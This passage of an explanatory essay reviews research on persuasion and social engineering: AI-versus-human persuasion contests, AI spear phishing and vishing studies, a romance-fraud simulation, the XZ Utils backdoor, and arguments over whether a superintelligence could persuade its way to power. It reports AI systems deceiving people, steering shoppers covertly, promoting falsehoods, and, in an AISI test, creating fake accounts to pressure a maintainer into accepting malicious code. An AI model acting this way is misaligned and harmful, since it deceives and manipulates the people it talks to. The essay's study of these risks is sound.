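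Reports of suspicious email also create work. Employees in the trial by Lain and colleagues reported 7,191 messages besides the test emails. About half were harmless, and another third were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of them, so IT staff had to examine only about three every two days, but a company without such software would have had far more work. The tests can also disrupt a company. The company in this trial planned an email imitating a fraud in which criminals pose as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused too much confusion.

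Employees often look for a way round an inconvenient check, but inconvenience does not always explain poor security. In *Physical Location of Smart Key Activators*, Bullée, Montoya Morales and colleagues (2018) found that how far employees at Twente had to walk to the device that activates their electronic key made no difference to how likely they were to give the key away.

The hospitals in Hofling's experiment already banned telephone orders for medication, a rule that would have stopped the false doctor if nurses had followed it. But doctors saved time by telephoning, and a nurse who insisted on the rule could expect an angry doctor, so both sides had got used to ignoring it. More training would have told the nurses about a rule they already knew. A drug cabinet that unlocked only after a doctor had signed the order would have been harder to ignore, but it would also have delayed treatment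 in an emergency. The hospital could allow an exception for emergencies, but then an impostor would only have to claim that there was one.

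## AI systems against expert human persuaders

The trials of staff training mostly varied the targets and gave every persuader the same script. Measuring how much the persuader matters requires varying the persuader, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, 295 people and several AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 other people in a total of 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans, including one with four world debating champions. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, so they couldn't simply pick the analysis with the most striking result.

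Earlier studies compared AI systems with less skilled persuaders. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had participants debate either OpenAI's GPT-4 or each other in short debates. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But most people have had no training in persuasion and have little reason to try hard in an online experiment.

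### The contest

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were randomly matched with a human or an AI and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. For example, if people who started at 40 finished at 41 in the control group and at 54 after talking to a persuader, the effect would be 13 percentage points.

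The AI systems included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20, all with instructions to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
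| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners came from 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted to choose the ten policy proposals. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and each had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

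Lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the humans lost. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the top four persuaders in each expert group won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would have earned an extra £7.50.

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant. It also showed them what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After coaching, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Yet their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The 4.6 in the table may understate how much coaching helped,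 because it pools several experiments. The debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it when compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment.

Clark (2026) reported the study in *Import AI 462* under the heading of superpersuasion. The AI outperformed some very good human persuaders by about four points on a 100-point scale, and its effect was roughly 1.4 times that of the coached debaters. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That difference is large for a political campaign, but it is far from control over people, since slightly more than half of the opponents didn't change sides.

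### How much the humans differed

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, because an average can hide a few exceptionally persuasive individuals. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The estimates cover 275 people, because the 43 coached debaters each had one from before coaching and one from after.

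Most persuaders had too few conversations for a reliable score, about 8 each among the random laypeople and 25 among the coached debaters. A mediocre persuader who happened to meet agreeable participants could therefore score very high. To correct for this, the researchers used a model that pulls each estimate towards the average of the persuader's group. Without that adjustment, three persuaders' estimates were statistically significantly higher than the AI's. The researchers point out that chance would produce about 16 such results, but this is true only if every human was exactly as persuasive as the AI. Since the humans were clearly worse on average, chance should produce fewer, and one or two of the three might really be more persuasive than the AI. More conversations with the same three people would show whether they are.

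Persuaders within each group differed surprisingly little, with an estimated pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Debaters averaged 8.3 points, so that would put about 95% of them between 6.9 and 9.7. The researchers used the pooled figure for debaters because they detected no variation beyond chance in that group.

Nobody tested the persuaders' intelligence, but the narrow spread in their results limits how much it could have mattered. Even if intelligence explained every difference within a group, an extra standard deviation of intelligence would have added only 0.7 points. This fits the sales studies, in which mental ability hardly predicted how much people sold.

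However, the spread may be somewhat larger than 0.7. If laypeople differed that little, picking the best 87 of 1,154 without error would raise the average by about 1.3 points, but the tournament winners were 2.5 points better than the random laypeople. Practice and better pay may account for the rest, or laypeople may differ more in talent than the model's estimate implies.

The experiments also included no famous orators, politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople. If one person in a thousand has an extraordinary gift for persuasion, a sample of 275 would probably contain none of them.

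### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

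The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned less, but their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, whose share of a conversation correlated at just 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

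The role of claims is less certain than the role of throughput, because the researchers controlled speed and length directly, whereas the number of claims changed along with them. Even if the number of claims is what matters, it is unclear why. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents.

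An earlier and larger experiment supports the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible, whereas telling it to use deep canvassing made it less persuasive than that basic instruction did. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point.

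Kalla and Broockman found the opposite with human canvassers, whose arguments about immigration failed until they added stories. Perhaps volunteers on a doorstep don't have enough facts at hand, or people are less defensive with a chatbot than with a stranger at the door. Either way, the best technique for an AI may differ from the best one for a human.

*Nature* published similar results from real elections in the same week. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland, and found larger effects than video advertisements usually have. The bots moved some of Kamala Harris's supporters towards Donald Trump and vice versa, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The psychologist Tom Stafford found both papers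 reassuring. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he concluded that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a citizen's mind, only the kind of evidence and argument people have always used on each other.

That is less reassuring because the evidence is not always true. In the *Science* experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use more information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. But the false claims did not seem to make it more persuasive, because telling another model to invent facts did not make that model more persuasive.

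Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. On average, the AI was not clearly more persuasive when it argued against the theories, though those arguments produced more of the very large changes in belief.

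More encouragingly, the model's power to promote the theories fell by about two-thirds when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, and after a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. These participants had picked subjects they were undecided about, so the study provides little evidence about overturning a firm belief.

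### Does speed count as intelligence?

There is a good case that the AI won by being more intelligent. Standard intelligence tests reward speed, and Antonakis's managers had only 12 minutes for theirs. Bostrom counts a mind that works like a human's but much faster as a form of superintelligence. Most people would also consider someone extremely clever if they could recall dozens of relevant facts about any of ten policies without having researched them.

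Yet per word, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If it had found arguments that no human would think of, or had been unusually good at inferring participants' thoughts from their messages, it should have kept some advantage at human speed. This matters for the strong form of the claim about superintelligence, which relies on finding extraordinarily persuasive words. The benefit of sending ordinary words faster is limited by how fast people can read.

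Humans might gain the same advantage with preparation and help. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Without those limits, a debater with a file of prepared paragraphs and two assistants to search it might send 300 words in a few seconds. If that team matched the AI, good organisation would have made up for slower thinking.

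Comparisons between AI systems also help separate general ability from persuasiveness. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a persuasion gain of about 1.6 points. If that pattern continued, a million times more computing power would add about 9.5 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after their initial training. Making models bigger has so far improved their persuasion slowly, though computing power is only a rough measure of intelligence and nobody knows whether the pattern will continue.

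The researchers also made a small model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. They had it write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would work best. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so this isn't clear evidence that a system can persuade without much intelligence. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) gives clearer evidence. The language models it tested debated convincingly, but when judging debates, they agreed with human judges little more often than chance.

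Newer models have not scored much higher on this measure. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in the 2025 study, and the mix of models in the 2026 contest moved them by about 13. The issues and participants were different, so the comparison is rough. The small gap may mean that developers have not trained these models for persuasion, or that there is a limit to how much a single conversation can change someone's opinion.

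### Donations, signatures and free books

Participants lose nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 53, but in the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, being persuaded meant giving up money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

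The AI's lead was much larger here than on opinions, but it is harder to explain because the researchers didn't slow the AI down to test how much of its success came from throughput. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had influenced them, and found it more empathetic.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that piling up facts was the cause. AI systems asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to pig welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

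The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the studies could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. The poor result for facts is better evidence that effects on opinions and on signing differ.

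The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from existing supporters. Getting a supporter to sign is useful to a campaign, but it is much easier than getting people to act against their own interests, as some scenarios about superintelligence require.

A persuader can easily steer shoppers who have no strong preference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a free e-book from a catalogue, a fifth of which was secretly marked as sponsored. When they used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot tried to persuade them. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing,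 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and hardly anyone could say which books it had favoured.

The chatbot had a large effect on which free book people picked. But when the researchers then offered $1 in exchange for the book, only about a third of people kept it, and the chatbot's persuasion did not detectably raise that share.

### What remained after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced the AI's lead to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

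The AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero, unlike the humans'. So its long, fast messages don't seem to have produced agreement that wore off sooner. The follow-up was not part of the registered plan, and people who answer a survey months later may not be typical.

Shorter follow-ups fit the same gradual decline. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after just over a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is an exception, as the effect on moral judgements was no weaker after two weeks. But only about 50 people took part, and the later result was barely statistically significant after the researchers removed two outliers.

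The fading of persuasive effects matters most when a persuader needs someone's help for months, as Matt and Sweat needed Joyce Mitchell's. But an AI could talk to such a helper every day, and none of these experiments included daily conversations.

### Getting people to listen

All these participants had agreed to a conversation, and most were being paid for it. In the *Nature* experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had no rule to follow, no supervisor to consult and no reason to end the chat early. They also talked to strangers by text, and a friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than either the AI or the debaters.

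In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of a commercial product and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used a normal version for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

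Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, the hidden campaign would have shifted the result by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to rule out chance, and the open conversation by an estimated 21 points.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. This rarity only partly explains the weak result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD among people whom the hidden arguments did reach. A typical mention took 54 words in the middle of a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

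A cleverer chatbot might have found more opportunities to persuade, and the researchers had told theirs to be restrained. But pushing harder puts users off. Even this mild version led people to rate the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An AI that persuades through long conversations needs people to keep talking to it, and these users could leave at any time.

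## AI systems as social engineers

The participants in those persuasion experiments risked at most a £1 bonus, whereas fraud victims lose passwords and savings. Because researchers can't steal from people, they have tested smaller acts that often come before such losses, such as clicking a link in a phishing email, installing an app for an online friend, or reading out an invented password over the phone.

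### Emails by experts and by AI

Spear phishing is phishing that uses facts about the recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested it on 101 university volunteers who expected "targeted marketing emails". An AI system searched the web for information about each person in its group, then wrote and sent the email without human help. It got 54% of them to click, the same share as human experts.

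The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI doing 28 percentage points worse than the experts to 27 points better. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports on the same 101 people, so it does not independently confirm the result.

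A much larger experiment gave the human and the AI the same task. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university during phishing training that the university had announced beforehand. A senior researcher experienced in phishing wrote to 100 of them, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing each email. AI models did the same job for 3,310 others, and the rest got a generic email.

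| Experiment | Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary spam | About 25 | 12% |
| | Human experts, one email for all | About 25 | 54% |
| | AI, personalised | About 25 | 54% |
| | AI, personalised, with human corrections | About 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Human, generic | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| | AI, generic | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | AI, personalised | 3,177 | 10.4% |
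| | Human, personalised | 99 | 24.2% |

Here the human was more than twice as successful as the AI, and the difference is too large to be chance. But Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on one graphics card, because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid online services. In a small trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets. So the experiment shows that a skilled human can beat a small AI model, but not how the best models of 2026 would have done.

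Czybik and colleagues also report that personalising the AI's emails nearly tripled the click rate. However, the AI could only personalise emails to employees with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any, so the comparison is between different kinds of people. A few hundred generic emails did go to employees with public information, and about 6% of those emails led to a click. The click rate for personalised emails was less than double that.

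More information about the target didn't always help. The AI's click rate was about 12% among people with little or moderate public information, but only 6.3% among those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase and drift off the subject when given a long profile. People with large public profiles may also get more unwanted email and be warier of it.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. In the study, 180 American workers judged AI-written phishing emails containing four levels of detail about their own jobs. Each extra level raised the odds of a worker saying they'd click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But a wrong detail, or one that nobody at that workplace would put in an email, made the email look fake. The workers knew that every email was fake, so their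 answers are poor evidence of how many would really click. The same goes for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which people rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails.

People who click a link in a phishing email may still not enter their login details. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), a study at a large university, found that AI-written and human-written emails had "strikingly similar" effects. In one experiment, about 10% of recipients entered their login details.

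### Older adults

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested 268 AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a human fraudster.

These results also don't show that older people are harder to fool than the students, 54% of whom clicked. The students got emails about their own research, while the older volunteers got standard ones, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. They also knew they were in a study about emails and got up to three within a few days.

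One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam. His bank had declined the payment, which protected him without making him any less trusting.

### A week of friendly messages

Romance fraudsters spend weeks or months winning someone's trust before they mention an investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated this trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. For a week, each volunteer exchanged messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each, believing both were human, though one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with about ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners with about four (18%).

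The volunteers also trusted the AI more, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted that.

With so few people, the gap in installations may be partly luck. If all four people who installed the app the human recommended also installed the AI's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure is 18%. The apps also differed. The humans recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may just have preferred the tool.

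The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, bosses who threaten them. But a real scammer may also be handling dozens of conversations at once, which makes it hard to listen well. An AI can give each person its full attention no matter how many others it is talking to.

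Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked. New workers copied and pasted messages from scripts, so they could start without experience or unusual social skills. They dropped targets who were poor, sceptical or slow to reply. But once a target trusted them, they had to hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who got the target to pay.

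How the gangs assign their people is some of the better evidence that a persuader's skill matters. To make money, they use almost anyone for the friendly chat but save their best people for when the victim has something to lose. The AI in the experiment only handled the friendly chat and made a request that the volunteer could grant without losing anything.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

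### Automated phone calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that makes fraudulent phone calls by itself ("vishing" is phishing by voice). The researchers hired 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls from ViKing, two of them harmless. In the third, the AI posed as someone with a reason to ask for the secretary's password or social security number, or the chief executive's direct number.

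Judging by the counts of failed calls, 124 of the 240 people (52%) gave the information away. The rate depended heavily on the instructions. Of the 60 people told only to be professional, 46 complied (77%). Of the 60 told that the company had already suffered such attacks and that they had a duty to protect its information, 20 did (33%). This fits the trials of staff training, in which a recent warning helped a lot but left many people vulnerable.

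People were also somewhat more careful with more sensitive information. About 61% gave away the executive's number, but only 44% gave away the password. However, the information was fictional, and the participants had little to lose. The results include no human caller for comparison, and the success rate of the callers in the real help-desk attacks is unknown. A later study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), played people the opening lines of scam calls in human and artificial voices, but it didn't ask them to give anything away.

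### More attempts or better attempts

An AI can deceive more people by making more attempts for the same money or by succeeding more often per attempt. News reports about AI fraud often don't distinguish between these, although the two need different defences.

The German university experiment is an example of the first. At seven minutes per email, the human expert could write 60 in a seven-hour day and expect about 15 clicks. The AI needed 45 seconds per email, so in the same time it could write 560 and expect about 58 clicks, about four times as many, even though each of its emails was less than half as likely to get a click. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 29 cents per click. If the expert earned $34.55 an hour, the average American wage in early 2024, each click on the expert's emails would cost about $17.

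The romance experiment is an example of the second. Suppose 100 people each spend a week chatting with a stranger. At the rates Gressel and colleagues found, 18 would install the app for a human and 46 for the AI, a gain of 28 from the same number of attempts.

An attacker who needs one particular administrator's password benefits only from a higher chance of success with each target. On the German figures, the human would be the better choice for that attacker, with a 24% chance against the AI's 10%. The AI would suit an attacker who would accept anybody's password.

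Heiding and colleagues (2024) estimated the profit from fraudulent emails written by human experts and by AI. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. With a click rate of 54% for both kinds of email, each email brings in about $1.73 on average before costs. An expert who spends half an hour writing one, at the average American wage, loses about $15.50. The AI's email costs 5 cents and a minute of someone's time, leaving a profit of about $1.10.

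That estimate is shaky. The 2.35% comes from ordinary online marketing, because nobody had a good figure for fraud. The model also assumes the experts spend half an hour on each recipient, although in the experiment they wrote one email for their whole group. If the model spread that half-hour over 25 people, the experts would make about $1.03 per person, nearly as much as the AI. The AI's real advantage is with large, varied groups, for whom no single email would work.

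Official fraud totals don't separate these effects, or even distinguish AI fraud from human fraud. Heiding and Lermen cite an FBI figure of nearly $4.9 billion in losses among Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, but that figure covers all kinds of online fraud.

Defenders can use AI on a large scale too. The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%, which would make the filter unusable in an office.

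### A patient contributor and a tired maintainer

The XZ Utils attack, one of the most worrying attempts at social engineering in recent years, was aimed mainly at one man, and no AI is known to have taken part. XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, a Finnish volunteer, had maintained it almost alone for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

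In the spring of 2022, other accounts with almost no other online history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by early 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door, which would have let whoever held a secret key take over many of the computers that installed it.

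Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the back door by accident a month later. He was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that logging in to his test machines took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the back door had mostly reached test versions of Linux, not the versions that companies run on their servers.

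Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan or proved who ran the other accounts. Whoever built the back door was technically very skilled, but the messages pressuring Collin were ordinary complaints. The pretext worked because most of it was true. Jia Tan did the work for more than two years, and Collin badly needed the help. A call-back check would have been useless, since there was no employer to call. Freund caught the attack by looking at what the software did, so he didn't have to judge Jia Tan's character.

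In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an Anthropic model created fake accounts to pressure a real maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

Refusing a stranger is much easier than refusing someone who has been helping for two years. Few human attackers can spend that long on one volunteer, but an AI that writes good code could be a helpful contributor to thousands of projects at once.

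## From persuasion to power: the argument about superintelligence

An AI that wins the trust of a few software maintainers is still a long way from controlling a company or a country. The argument that a superintelligence could talk its way to power needs five premises:

1. A more intelligent mind is better at persuading people.
2. Skill at persuasion can rise far above the level of the best humans.
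3. The persuader can reach the right people and keep their attention.
4. One success is enough.
5. Nobody can undo that success in time.

Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8^5). But most of the premises are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a persuader who can approach a million people needs less skill than one who can approach only one guard.

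### Hawking's cat

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued against the idea that intelligence brings power over others. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was far cleverer than the cat, but his disability prevented him from picking it up, and he couldn't have talked it into the carrier even after a career spent studying cats. An AI on a server has no body, so it too would have to get what it wants by talking. Cegłowski added that a superintelligence might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

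The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in 2017. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that humans are much easier to persuade than cats because we act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. It adds that an AI could hire someone through an odd-job website to put the cat in the carrier, and that a patient owner could train the cat with rewards.

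Much of this reply is about incentives rather than persuasion, since wages and cat treats work for anyone who has them to give. The best support for expecting intelligence to help with persuasion is that people do respond to reasons, and a persuader who understood someone's aims and beliefs very well could find reasons that a less intelligent one would miss.

However, language also gives people defences that cats lack. People can call someone to check that a request is genuine, or require two signatures before anyone acts on it. They can even reject an argument they can't answer. Cegłowski described visitors in robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. A sensible listener still turns them away because they look and behave like a cult. He borrowed the idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man believed every crackpot history he read, then believed the rebuttals,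 and finally decided not to trust his judgement of such arguments. This defence doesn't weaken as the arguments get better, but it also leads people to reject strange claims that are true.

Cegłowski also cited the emus that outlasted Australian soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s. MIRI answered that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. This is a fair reason not to rely on experiments in which the AI gets only one conversation. But people, unlike rats, can spread warnings about the methods used against them, as they do with fraud.

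The computer scientists Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they compare manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone. A human is much better at this than another dog, but mainly because the human can offer something tastier.

They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Mayors scored about 0.6 SD above average, members of parliament 0.7 and doctors 1.2, so the people who lead others are not the ones with the highest scores. That may only show that medical schools select by exam results and voters don't. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 SD above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at firms with 250 or more. This is consistent with intelligence helping people to lead, though large firms may just prefer to hire clever people.

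### Is there a ceiling?

Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because an ordinary adult can already play it perfectly. Unpredictability can also limit how skilled anyone can become at a task, and some sceptics think it does so in persuasion. Chess and mathematics have fixed rules and clear results, so skill builds up and a few people dominate everyone else. Politics has neither, and famous leaders usually rise to power only once, in one country.

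Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* bases a similar argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. If errors double every day, knowing the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days (2^10 is 1,024), and knowing them a million times more precisely extends it by about 20. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how far this affects the whole brain. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control of a person.

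But a persuader doesn't need a long forecast. Readers replied that a good pinball player can't predict the ball's path either, but keeps it within reach of the flippers. A persuader in conversation can likewise watch each reaction and adjust the next sentence. This works only while the conversation continues, which may be one reason the effects in the AI experiments faded. Heninger and Johnson also accept that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable, and a persuader who talks to millions of people needs to predict only the averages.

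Conversation also limits how much information the two sides can exchange. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter, or roughly five per word. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in about 20 bits a second, however fast the AI writes. Someone who types 40 words a minute sends back about three. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, and typing one bit about each at that speed would take nearly a million years.

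This is a strong argument against the possibility of controlling a person like a puppet, which would presumably take detailed knowledge of the brain, but a much weaker one against finding the right thing to say. A shout of "Fire!" can empty a building, and 33 bits are enough to pick out one person among eight billion. An AI could also learn about someone from years of old messages or from a camera. MIRI mentions that software can work out a person's heart rate from a webcam picture of their face.

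Another reply is that people are bad at judging how much skill lies above their own. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable from 2025, describes Mr Humman, a small-town chess player who believes he has reached a "top tier" where nobody is simply better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. The master beats him while playing two other games and editing an essay, and Humman puts his loss down largely to luck.

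The parable is a good reason not to assume that the best human persuaders are near the limit. But chess is known to have a high ceiling, so the comparison can't show that persuasion has one too. Chess players could see large, stable differences in skill among themselves long before computers beat them. The human persuaders in the 2026 contest differed very little within each group, as they would if the ceiling were low, though a group of beginners at a difficult game might also differ very little.

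### Two predictions

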